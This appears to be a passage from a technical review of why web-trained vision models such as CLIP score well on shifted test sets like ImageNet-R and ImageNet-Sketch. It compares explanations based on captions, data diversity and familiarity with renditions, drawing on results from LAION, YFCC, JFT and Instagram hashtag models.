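For a batch of N images, S_image holds the similarities between the image embeddings, and S_text holds the similarities between the descriptions of their classes. The extra term rewards the network for placing images of related classes near each other. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, adding it raised ID accuracy from 58.7% to 65.6% and ImageNet-R accuracy from 10.6% to 15.0%. The training images were the same, so the text must have caused the improvement. But without a baseline for TinyImageNet models, it is unclear how much of the ImageNet-R gain exceeds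 what the higher ID accuracy would predict.

### Better transfer is not the same as robustness

Some of the strongest results for training on captions concern transfer, which means using an encoder for a new task with labelled examples. In a robustness test, the task stays the same but the images change, and there are no new examples to train on. An encoder that places all drawings far from all photographs could still transfer well to drawings, because the new classifier would learn from drawings. In a robustness test, a classifier fitted only to photographs would fail on those drawings.

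Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared how well SimCLR and CLIP transfer to other tasks. Both models used a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained on the same images with the same cropping and recolouring. The main difference was whether the model learned to match an image to another copy of it or to its caption. They fitted linear probes for 12 tasks, including recognising cars, food and textures. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

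| Training images | SimCLR | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, about 120,000 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Conceptual Captions, 2 million | 54.5 | 65.3 |
| YFCC, 100,000 | 55.5 | 34.7 |
| YFCC, 500,000 | 55.4 | 58.8 |

More images made almost no difference to SimCLR, while CLIP improved by 12 points on Conceptual Captions. Both methods made only half as many passes through the 2-million-image set, so the results for that set may understate their performance. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that a caption can be worth more than any number of additional images.

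That holds only for good captions or large datasets. COCO's captions were written by paid workers who were told to describe the important parts of the picture, whereas YFCC's are whatever Flickr users wrote. Replacing the YFCC captions with machine-written descriptions raised CLIP's score on 100,000 images from 34.7% to 54.8%. On COCO, drawing at random from five captions per image raised the score from 57.5% to 61.3%.

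Another of their COCO experiments suggests that some of this benefit is possible without language. They changed SimCLR to match each image with a different image that shared at least one object. SimCLR's average rose from 56.0% to 58.7%, higher than CLIP's with one caption per image. As on PACS, telling the model which different pictures belong together helped, and labels could do this without a text encoder.

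Liu and colleagues also found that text supervision had an advantage in transfer. Their matched CLIP and DINO encoders were about equal on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 74.7% at classifying car models against DINO's 54.1%, and 52.3% on bird species against 43.0%. DINO was slightly ahead on flowers.

Their study of the embeddings is more directly relevant to style. They looked for pairs of images that one encoder placed close together (cosine similarity above 0.8) and the other far apart (below 0.5). Pairs that only CLIP placed close together tended to share an object or printed text, even when their styles differed, while pairs that only DINO placed close together tended to share colours and style. The argument about captions predicts this pattern, but the pairs were chosen for extreme disagreement. In a numerical check, CLIP separated images of different letters and digits better than DINO,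 with an average similarity of 0.71 against 0.88. The two differed by only 0.02 on simple visual patterns, and the check did not compare photographs with drawings.

Liu and colleagues' robustness tests cannot settle the matter either. They used ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10. Both consist of ordinary photographs, so a model would gain little from ignoring style.

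A model may place different styles close together and still misclassify them. Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP on several styles, including quick doodles of some classes, and tested it on doodles of other classes. When half the captions named the style, the embeddings of doodles stayed apart from those of other images, and accuracy was 1.7%. When no caption named the style, the embeddings of doodles were closer to those of other images, but accuracy was only 0.7%. The network's earlier layers still processed doodles differently from other images.

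Sketches gave a more encouraging result, since what a model learns about sketches of some objects can carry over to others, though not reliably. For a CLIP model trained mostly on photographs, adding sketches of other classes did not help if those classes were also possible answers in the test (19.2% against 19.5%), perhaps because the model learned that any sketch must show one of them. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers raised accuracy to 27.1%.

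### Predictions for image-only models

The argument from captions also depends on varied images, because a caption can connect photographs with drawings only if the training set contains both. When Ruan and colleagues left the test style out of the encoder's training images, the average log-likelihood of the correct labels in their hardest test fell from −0.8 to −4.2. The need for varied images also explains why adding captions to ImageNet photographs did not make Fang and colleagues' models more robust, since there were few drawings for the captions to connect. Their text-free YFCC classifier is also compatible with the argument, because the class labels it learned from could connect different styles.

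The two explanations disagree about encoders trained on varied images with no labels or text at all. The data-diversity explanation gives each set of training images D a single line β_D. If captions add robustness of their own, the line also depends on the kind of training, and on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

β_{D, captions}(x) > β_{D, images only}(x)

at the same ImageNet accuracy x. Image-only models should then stay near the ImageNet line on these two test sets, or at least clearly below image-text models, however varied their training images. On ImageNetV2 there should be little difference. The gap on ImageNet-Sketch might be smaller than on ImageNet-R, since SimCLR turns about a fifth of its copies grey and so already trains the encoder to ignore colour. Models trained on hashtags should be robust if users put the same tags on drawings and photographs. If Xue and colleagues are right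 about detailed captions, they should still fall short of CLIP.

The classifier affects which version of the argument a comparison can test. Ruan and colleagues' version concerns the encoder, so the advantage of captions should remain with a linear probe trained on ImageNet photographs. If an image-only model matched CLIP on ImageNet-R with such a probe, at equal ImageNet accuracy and without training images chosen to resemble the test set, that would be strong evidence against their version. Xue and colleagues expect the advantage only in zero-shot classification, because a probe trained on labels can learn to rely on the grass again, so the same result would not refute them.

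## The case that the test images were already familiar from training

ImageNet's rules excluded the drawings and other renditions that make up ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but web scrapes have no such rules. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen many sketches, cartoons and embroideries, so its high scores on these two test sets may show only that it can classify the kinds of picture it was trained on. On this view, web-trained models are not unusually robust, because the two sets are not a distribution shift for them.

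Renditions are common on the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that they make up 13.9% of LAION-200M, a version of the public LAION-400M collection of captioned web images with near-copies removed, against 1.2% of ImageNet's training images. The estimates come from classifiers built to separate photographs from renditions. With a stricter threshold, the share in LAION-200M was still 7.9%, or about 16 million images. Copies of the test images are rarer. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, and 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set.

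Familiar styles would raise a web-trained model's OOD accuracy directly. Using ImageNet as the only ID test set could exaggerate the effect.

### Two in-distribution test sets instead of one

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed that the choice of ID test set can reverse a ranking. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection that Fang and colleagues had used. The ImageNet group included some CLIP models, which learned from captions that put the class name after "A photo of a". To build an ID test set for YFCC, the researchers searched the images' tags for ImageNet class names, kept images that matched exactly one class, and held out 50 images for each of 451 classes.

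They then plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against each kind of ID accuracy. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models' line lay above the ImageNet models' line, except among very weak models, so the YFCC models looked more robust. With YFCC accuracy on the horizontal axis, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher.

A model can look robust when its ID accuracy is measured on another model's training distribution. Suppose a model trained on ImageNet scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on YFCC, a model trained on YFCC scores 40% on ImageNet and 60% on YFCC, and both score 50% on a shifted test set. If ID accuracy is measured on ImageNet, the YFCC model looks more robust because it matches the ImageNet model on the shifted set despite its lower ID accuracy. If ID accuracy is measured on YFCC, the ImageNet model looks more robust for the same reason.

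Multi-ID effective robustness uses both accuracies at once. If x is a model's accuracy on the first ID test set and y its accuracy on the second, the baseline is

logit(β(x, y)) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b

and effective robustness is again what the model achieves beyond it:

ρ = acc_OOD − β(acc_1, acc_2)

The fit is now a plane instead of a line. In the invented example, if the weights w_x and w_y were equal, both models would have the same predicted OOD accuracy, and neither would count as more robust.

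Fitting the plane requires models with many different combinations of x and y. Shi and colleagues therefore took pairs of datasets and trained models on 5% to 50% of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They trained 103 models on ImageNet and YFCC, and 107 on ImageNet and a 15-million-image sample of LAION. The table gives the LAION results. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the baseline accounts for, and ρ is the group average in percentage points.

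| Test set | R², ImageNet only | R², both ID sets | ρ of LAION models, ImageNet only | ρ of LAION models, both | ρ of ImageNet models, ImageNet only | ρ of ImageNet models, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 | −1.21 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 | −9.45 | −0.54 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 | −7.63 | −0.72 |
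| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 | −1.90 | 1.14 |
| Average | | | 5.96 | 0.00 | −5.05 | −0.02 |

ImageNet accuracy alone barely predicts how this mixed group of models will do on ImageNet-R. Adding LAION accuracy makes the prediction nearly exact, and the LAION models' average advantage drops from 5.96 to zero. That drop understates the change, because the researchers fitted both baselines through all the models, not just the ImageNet ones. This put the ImageNet models below the single-ID line, so the original gap between the groups was 11 points. For YFCC models, average ρ fell from 2.59 to 0.77.

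Ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, without any text, also seem more robust than ones trained on CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 is the only ID test set. On CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected version of that test set, the ImageNet models' average ρ was 3.9 points, but it fell to 0.6 when the baseline also used ImageNet accuracy.

Some models that were not used in the fit kept an advantage. An open-source CLIP model trained on all of LAION-400M had an average ρ of 22.6 points by the old measure and 1.3 by the new one, but its ρ on ImageNet-R was still 7.5 points by the new measure. SLIP models, which combine CLIP's objective with SimCLR's, averaged 3.2 points after training on YFCC, while plain CLIP models from the same developers averaged −1.3. This suggests that adding an image-only objective made CLIP more robust without any new images. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from this, because SimCLR's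 altered copies of the training images may amount to a different training distribution.

### What the second test set controls for

A good fit shows that two accuracies predict a third, but it doesn't show why. The LAION test set presumably contains renditions too, so a model that is good at renditions will score higher on it. Holding LAION accuracy constant then removes part of the ability that ImageNet-R is meant to measure. The method assumes that the two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the shifted set. This assumption is reasonable for ImageNet and YFCC, which are both largely Flickr photographs, but more doubtful for LAION, because perhaps one in seven of its pictures is a rendition.

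Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, accepted that no model stands out when YFCC serves as an additional reference, but they used only ImageNet because zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust when measured against it. Both choices are defensible. The single-ID measure is useful for predicting which of two models that are equally accurate on ImageNet photographs will be more accurate on sketches. The multi-ID measure is better for finding out whether a model loses unusually little accuracy outside its own training distribution, which is closer to what most people mean by robustness.

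The biggest limitation is that evaluators must know what every model learned from and be able to draw a labelled test set from it. That excludes OpenAI's own CLIP, models trained on JFT or private Instagram photographs, and most current large models. If an image collection has no captions or tags, someone would have to label the test images by hand. The method could handle more than two training sets, but fitting the baseline would require training many more models. Like the ordinary measure, it also needs OOD accuracy to follow a clear trend among models with the same training data.

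Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the shifted test sets may no longer be out-of-distribution for models trained on web data. Their method cannot test this because it does not change the training images.

### Removing the training images closest to the test set

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) changed the training images. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their embeddings in an existing CLIP model, which reflects both content and style. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of ImageNet-Sketch images when LAION contained nothing very similar, and 69% when it contained near-copies. That correlation could arise because typical, easily recognised drawings also appear often on the web.

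To test for a causal effect, they made LAION no more similar to each test set than ImageNet is. For every test image t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and noted its similarity, s_t. They then deleted every LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > s_t

so that no test image had a closer relative in LAION than in ImageNet. They also added the ImageNet training images to LAION, which put the closest ImageNet relatives in both collections. Finally they trained new CLIP models from scratch. The table gives accuracy in percent.

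| LAION images removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Deleting 8.3 million training images that closely resembled the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch reduced CLIP's lead over the ImageNet trend only from about 36 points to about 31. The model trained without those images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, while an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ID accuracy, 68.3%, should score about 14%.

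LAION was not noticeably more similar to ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than ImageNet was, so little had to be deleted from it for these test sets. Near-copies and similar images in the training data therefore cannot explain why a web-trained model does well on unusual photographs.

The deletions left many drawings in the training set. They removed a sketch of a dog if it was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet picture was, but left most sketches of other animals and objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noted this. They did not try to remove all sketches, because that would need a nearly perfect detector and a decision about borderline cases such as tattoos.

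### Training on photographs alone

A year later, an overlapping group built the detector for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept its fine texture. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time. The team trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there. They left out the less certain images and kept 57 million photographs as LAION-Natural and 16 million renditions as LAION-Rendition.

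The same classifiers showed that, after the 2023 deletions, renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the most heavily pruned training set, or more than 11 million images.

The researchers then trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, with and without renditions. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five photographic test sets and seven rendition test sets, drawn from ImageNet's variants and DomainNet. Some rendition test sets contain stray photographs, so the last column gives accuracy after the classifiers removed them.

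| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by about half, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. The proportional drop was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so collecting more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

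Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, models trained on renditions rose well above the ImageNet line, while models trained only on photographs fell much closer to it. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, all the LAION models had about the same effective robustness, whichever images they were trained on. Familiarity with renditions thus explains much of CLIP's robustness to renditions but almost none of its robustness to unusual photographs.

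The experiment has two minor weaknesses. Its strict thresholds excluded nearly two-thirds of LAION, including collages and other pictures that mix photographs with drawing, which might have helped a model connect the two. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not match the objects shown in the two collections. If photographs and renditions on the web tend to show different things, some of the change in accuracy may come from the subjects rather than the style.

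### Variety or familiarity

The experiment with photographs counts against the broadest form of the data-diversity explanation, which is that any kind of variety makes a model robust to every shift. The 57 million web photographs almost certainly cover far more subjects and settings than ImageNet's 1.28 million, yet they did little to improve performance on sketches.

A narrower form of the data-diversity explanation remains viable, in which variety helps when it resembles the shift in the test. Familiarity is the extreme case, where the training images include the test style itself. Under both accounts, each training distribution D has its own line β_D, and the images determine where it lies. To that extent, the familiarity argument is a more specific version of the data-diversity explanation. The two explanations differ on styles that no training image shows. If familiarity is the full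 explanation, a varied training set should not help with those styles.

Kempf and colleagues measured how much familiarity with sketches contributes to accuracy on them in their small CLIP models. Compared with training mostly on photographs, adding sketches of the tested objects along with every other style raised accuracy on sketches by 24.8 points. Adding the other styles alone raised it by 10.6 points, so variety accounted for 43% of the gain and direct familiarity for the rest.

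Kempf and colleagues' results also suggest why the two LAION experiments came out so differently. Accuracy reached 36.9% when the training set included the other styles and sketches of unrelated objects, but no sketches of the tested objects. A model can apparently learn from sketches of some objects to recognize sketches of others. Millions of renditions remained in the training set after the 2023 deletions, while the photographs-only set had almost none. Kempf and colleagues offer this as a likely but unproven explanation of the 2023 result.

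Whether that ability counts as robustness depends partly on the definition. A model trained on sketched cats and photographed dogs that can recognise a sketched dog has done more than recall its training images, but it has not handled an unfamiliar style.

These results don't show whether captions matter. If captions help in the way proposed, the training set must still contain both photographs and drawings, so CLIP would do badly on renditions after seeing only photographs. Every LAION model in the two experiments was a CLIP model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect models trained with other objectives to behave the same way, based on work by Fang and colleagues, but they did not test this.

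### Finding images that are still new

If the standard test sets are familiar from training, researchers measuring robustness have to control the training images or find less familiar test images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends training from scratch as the safest option, because pre-trained weights may carry information about the test styles. It found that accuracy on the test style rose when more pre-trained layers stayed frozen, which suggests that much of the performance came from pre-training. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets further from ImageNet.

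In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made test images that a web scrape is very unlikely to contain. They distorted ImageNet photographs in six ways, for instance by rebuilding them as mosaics of small unrelated pictures or by covering them with patches of other images. They simplified the task to 16 classes. A large vision transformer, trained as a CLIP model on two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 88.2% when a checkerboard pattern changed the photographs' brightness, 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the photographs covered with patches.

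These are severe losses, but the distortions are hard for people too, and the best of the 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of them. Some web-trained models can therefore handle images that were almost certainly not in their training data. However, the distortions are computer-generated, not a natural distribution shift, so they are only indirect evidence of how models handle sketches or odd camera angles.

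Having seen similar pictures may also matter less than the familiarity argument assumes. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP models on some image styles and tested them on another. A test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M only weakly predicted whether the fine-tuned model would classify it correctly. How closely the original CLIP model had matched the image to the text of its correct label was a far better predictor. Accuracy was almost zero for some of the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched. This is less informative than the weak result for image similarity, because the text match comes close to measuring whether CLIP could already classify the image. The weak result suggests that a model can have seen similar pictures without having learned what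 they show.

### Encoders trained on images chosen to resemble ImageNet

That distinction matters for encoders trained on images alone, because nothing in their training links a sketch to a photograph of the same kind of object. If exposure to a style is enough, image-only models trained on unfiltered web images should score above the ImageNet line on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. They may stay near the line, despite having seen many drawings, if the encoder also has to learn what the drawings depict. Teterwak and colleagues left image-only models such as DINOv2 to future work.

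DINOv2's developers selected web images for their similarity to benchmark images, which complicates the prediction. If the search mostly returned ImageNet-like photographs, the selected images include few renditions. The familiarity argument then predicts that the model will have high ImageNet accuracy but little effective robustness to renditions, and that a model trained on a raw scrape will do better on renditions relative to its ImageNet accuracy. But a similarity search can also match subjects across styles, and queries from a benchmark that contains paintings would return paintings. Running a rendition detector over the selected images would show whether they include many renditions.

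Choosing training images that resemble the test images can even raise scores on the shifted sets. In a 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept the 100 million LAION images that most resembled ImageNet's validation set and the five shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on them roughly matched one trained on 200 million. A high score on ImageNet-R after such selection is poor evidence that the model would handle styles that weren't used to choose its training images.

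This problem affects ObjectNet and ImageNet-A less, at least for models trained on raw web images, because LAION is about as dissimilar to them as ImageNet is. If an image-only model trained on uncurated data clearly outperformed ImageNet models on these test sets at equal in-distribution accuracy, familiarity with the test images would not explain the difference.

The choice of reference also affects how these models compare with CLIP. An encoder trained on ImageNet-like pictures, with a linear probe trained on ImageNet, is close to its training distribution when tested on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP is further from its own, so the single-ID baseline predicts lower accuracy for it on the shifted sets. The curated encoder could therefore have a lower ρ than CLIP even if both lost equally little accuracy outside their own training distributions, and the difference would not be evidence that captions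 make a model robust.

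## Supervised models trained on JFT and Instagram hashtags

Google and Facebook trained classifiers on hundreds of millions of web images several years before CLIP appeared. These classifiers learned from labels or hashtags, without captions or a text encoder, and used far more images than the controlled experiments with YFCC and LAION. If varied images are enough to make a model robust, the classifiers should lie above the line for ImageNet models, most clearly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but only some of them do.

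### How the images got their labels

Little is public about JFT-300M beyond its size and its number of classes. Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, quote Google as saying that an algorithm labels the images using a mixture of web signals, links between pages and user feedback. Just as little is public about JFT-3B, which is about ten times larger. Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, point out that Google calls its labels weak and noisy but also mentions semi-automatic annotation, which suggests that people checked some of them.

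The Instagram datasets are also private, but Mahajan and colleagues described how they built them. They chose a list of hashtags, downloaded public photos tagged with at least one, and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. They did not check whether the hashtags described the photos. Their largest dataset has 3.5 billion images and about 17,000 hashtags, taken from the nouns in WordNet, the lexical database on which ImageNet's classes are also based. A smaller dataset of 940 million images uses about 1,500 hashtags, which match the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

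A photo often has several hashtags, so the training target gives each of them an equal share. For a photo with a set H of K hashtags, the loss is

L = −(1/K) Σ_{h∈H} log p_h

where p_h is the probability that the network assigns to hashtag h. With one hashtag per photo, this is the ordinary classification loss.

Four years later Singh and colleagues, at the same company, extended the method to 3.6 billion images and about 27,000 hashtags, and called the resulting models SWAG ("Supervised Weakly through hashtAGs"). They kept hashtags for animals, plants, food, objects and events and dropped others, such as #newyork. Because a few hashtags are extremely common on Instagram and most are rare, the team repeated photos with rare hashtags about 100 times, until these photos made up 30% of the training examples.

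Mahajan and colleagues found 0.30% of the ImageNet validation images in the Instagram data and cite 1.78% for JFT-300M. If a network had memorised those images, its ID accuracy would be slightly inflated and its ρ would be too low.

### Small gains on ImageNetV2

Taori and colleagues included 30 models trained on extra data in their 2020 collection. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, these were the main ones with clearly positive effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had the highest value, 2.1 points. Several ResNeXt networks (a variant of ResNet) trained on Instagram hashtags reached about 1.5. Noisy Student, which used JFT-300M, reached 1.1, but a ResNet-101 trained on the same JFT images scored −0.23.

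For some of these networks, the collection also includes the same architecture trained only on ordinary ImageNet, which gives a cleaner comparison. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent and ρ on ImageNetV2 in points, without and with the extra images.

| Network | Extra images | ImageNet, without | ImageNet, with | ρ, without | ρ, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | Instagram, hashtags | 79.3 | 82.7 | −0.34 | 1.59 |
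| ResNet-50 | Instagram, labels from another network | 76.1 | 81.2 | −0.77 | 1.35 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC, labels from another network | 76.1 | 79.2 | −0.77 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M, its own labels | 77.4 | 79.2 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet, 11,000 classes | 78.3 | 76.2 | 0.27 | 2.09 |

Training on the Instagram photos raised the ResNeXt's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by about 6 points, about 2 more than its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts. The ResNet-152 has the highest ρ in the table, but its accuracy is 2 points below the ordinary version's on ImageNet and works out to about half a point below it on ImageNetV2.

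Big Transfer, a family of Google networks, gives another reason not to read much into these values. The five versions in the collection were trained on the full ImageNet, which has 21,841 classes and about ten times as many images as the standard set, and then fine-tuned on the standard 1,000 classes. All five lie below the line, with ρ between −0.31 and −1.35. The ResNet-152's training images came from the same source, but its ρ has the opposite sign. This should not happen if each training distribution has exactly one line. Most likely, details of the training procedure can shift ρ on ImageNetV2 by a point or two, which is as much as the extra data seems to shift it.

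At about the same time, Djolonga and colleagues tested 40 models on the same natural shifts and focused more on transfer learning. Taori and colleagues say the two studies reached similar conclusions.

Model size made little difference to ρ. The four Instagram ResNeXt networks range from 88 million to 829 million parameters. Their ImageNet accuracy rises with size from 82.7% to 85.4%, while ρ stays between 1.26 and 1.59 and is lowest for the largest network. Larger networks lie further along the same line, as they should if data diversity explains the robustness.

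### Two networks, the same JFT images

Noisy Student and the ResNet-101 were both trained on JFT-300M images, but only the ResNet-101 used Google's labels for them. For Noisy Student, a network trained on ImageNet first assigned ImageNet classes to the JFT images, and a larger network then learned from these labelled images. According to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), the training combined the noisily labelled images with ImageNet data and applied RandAugment, which makes random changes to them.

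The architecture and the random changes cannot explain the gap by themselves. EfficientNet-B7, a smaller network of the same family as Noisy Student, was trained with RandAugment on ImageNet alone and has a ρ of only 0.11. Noisy Student is much larger, with 480 million parameters, but greater size did not help the Instagram networks. The main remaining explanations are the labels and the order of training. Noisy Student was trained on JFT images throughout, whereas the ResNet-101 was fine-tuned last, which tends to reduce effective robustness. The Instagram networks kept a positive ρ after fine-tuning, though, so the order of training cannot fully explain the gap either. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter.

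The gap is also small, at 1.3 points, and each ImageNetV2 accuracy is uncertain by about one point. Duplicates may account for part of the gap. If the ResNet-101 had memorised every ImageNet validation image that appears in JFT, its ID accuracy would be too high by up to 0.4 points. Correcting for this would bring its ρ to about +0.2, which would still not indicate robustness.

### Large gains on renditions

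The same kinds of training data had a much larger effect on ImageNet-R, where the best model trained on extra data reached a ρ of 29.1. Noisy Student and networks trained on Instagram photos led on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but the JFT-trained ResNet-101 was not in the leading group. Several networks trained on YFCC and several trained on the full ImageNet had a ρ near or below zero.

The most useful comparison here is between the Instagram and YFCC models. Both series come from one 2019 project by Yalniz and colleagues, use the same architectures, and learned from labels assigned by another network. In the Instagram series, according to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, a large teacher network labelled 64 million images selected from 940 million, and a smaller network learned from them and was then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across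 the five architectures for which Taori and colleagues list both versions, ρ on ImageNetV2 averages 1.4 for Instagram and 0.7 for YFCC. On ImageNet-R, Instagram models are in the leading group, while YFCC models are close to the line or below it. The Instagram series also made some use of hashtags, but the most obvious explanation for the gap is the difference in images.

YFCC may have done so little here because the models learned ImageNet's classes from ImageNet itself. Fang and colleagues obtained a robust classifier from 15 million YFCC images without a text encoder, but their classifier never saw the ImageNet training set, and they averaged their results over several shifts. YFCC's images come from Flickr, which is a poorer source of renditions than a general web scrape, and other models trained on YFCC have done badly on ImageNet-R.

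Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which extra data helps on one shift and not on another. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each image is a point x in a space of d dimensions, scattered around μy with standard deviation σ. The shift changes the centre and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here Δ is a random direction, and α, β and γ are fixed numbers (β is not the baseline function). Suppose a linear classifier learns without any information about Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly at nearly a right angle to the one the classifier relies on, so the βΔ term hardly affects it. The result is

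Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Every such classifier falls on the same line, however many images it learned from. Pre-training on other images can put a classifier above the line if those images carry information about Δ. In the case of ImageNet-R, Δ would be the change from photographs to renditions. Instagram users post drawings, tattoos and cakes shaped like animals, and the photos that Flickr users took for ImageNet have less to teach about any of these.

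The number of renditions in the Instagram data is unknown. Taori and colleagues asked the dataset's makers but had no figure when they published, so familiarity with the test style could still explain the high scores.

Models trained without extra images can also reach a high ρ on ImageNet-R. One network, trained only on ImageNet to resist deliberately altered images, has added layers that remove noise from its internal signals. It reached a ρ of 22.7 points, and its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 5.7 points. DeepAugment, which alters training images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, reached a ρ of 11.2 points when combined with a second technique. Neither approach helped in the same way on ImageNetV2.

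### Hashtags against captions, without fine-tuning

Unlike CLIP, all the Instagram networks above were fine-tuned on ImageNet before testing. In earlier work on a smaller problem, Miller and colleagues showed how much this can matter. They applied ordinary ImageNet classifiers directly to CIFAR-10, whose ten classes ImageNet also covers, by ignoring the outputs for all other classes. On the re-collected CIFAR-10.2, these classifiers lay above the line for models trained on CIFAR-10, and even above two CLIP models. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they followed that line.

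Singh and colleagues did the same with SWAG on ImageNet. Both the hashtags and the ImageNet classes correspond to WordNet entries, so they could convert scores for hashtags into scores for classes without a text encoder and without any ImageNet training images. This still left the problem that popular hashtags receive high scores simply because they are popular. To correct for it, they adjusted the class probabilities p with a method called Platt scaling:

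p′ = softmax(diag(w) p + b)

They fitted the weights w and offsets b on the test images so that the predictions, taken together, were spread evenly over the classes, without using the images' labels.

The table compares SWAG with CLIP and with ALIGN, a Google image-text model trained on a billion captioned images. RegNetY is a convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer. The last column gives ρ on ImageNetV2, calculated from the line that Recht and colleagues published.

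| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ρ, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 5.7 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 70.1 | – | 5.5 |
| SWAG RegNetY 128GF, scaled | 75.3 | 71.1 | 64.3 | 7.7 |
| SWAG RegNetY 128GF, unscaled | 65.1 | 60.2 | 54.2 | 8.1 |
| SWAG RegNetY 32GF, scaled | 73.6 | 69.1 | 49.9 | 7.6 |
| SWAG RegNetY 32GF, unscaled | 62.2 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 8.5 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, scaled | 72.3 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 6.4 |
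| SWAG ViT-H/14, unscaled | 62.8 | 57.7 | 52.4 | 8.2 |

On ImageNetV2, a model that learned only from hashtags is at least as robust as CLIP. Its ρ of 6 to 8 points is several times that of the fine-tuned Instagram networks. Platt scaling, which adapts the model to each test set, doesn't explain this result, because ρ is at least as high without it. The comparison assumes that all the scores come from the same version of ImageNetV2, which has easier and harder versions. The single-ID baseline may exaggerate the robustness of both the hashtag model and CLIP, but this matters less for comparing them with each other than for comparing either with an ImageNet classifier.

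CLIP leads the best SWAG model by 8 points on ObjectNet, but by less than one point on ImageNet. This would fit Xue and colleagues' argument that detailed captions help against unusual backgrounds. But the ObjectNet gap is weak evidence about captions, because the SWAG scores there depend heavily on how the outputs are adjusted. Platt scaling raises the score of the largest RegNetY by 10 points and lowers that of the next largest by 9, and without scaling the smaller network does better than the larger one.

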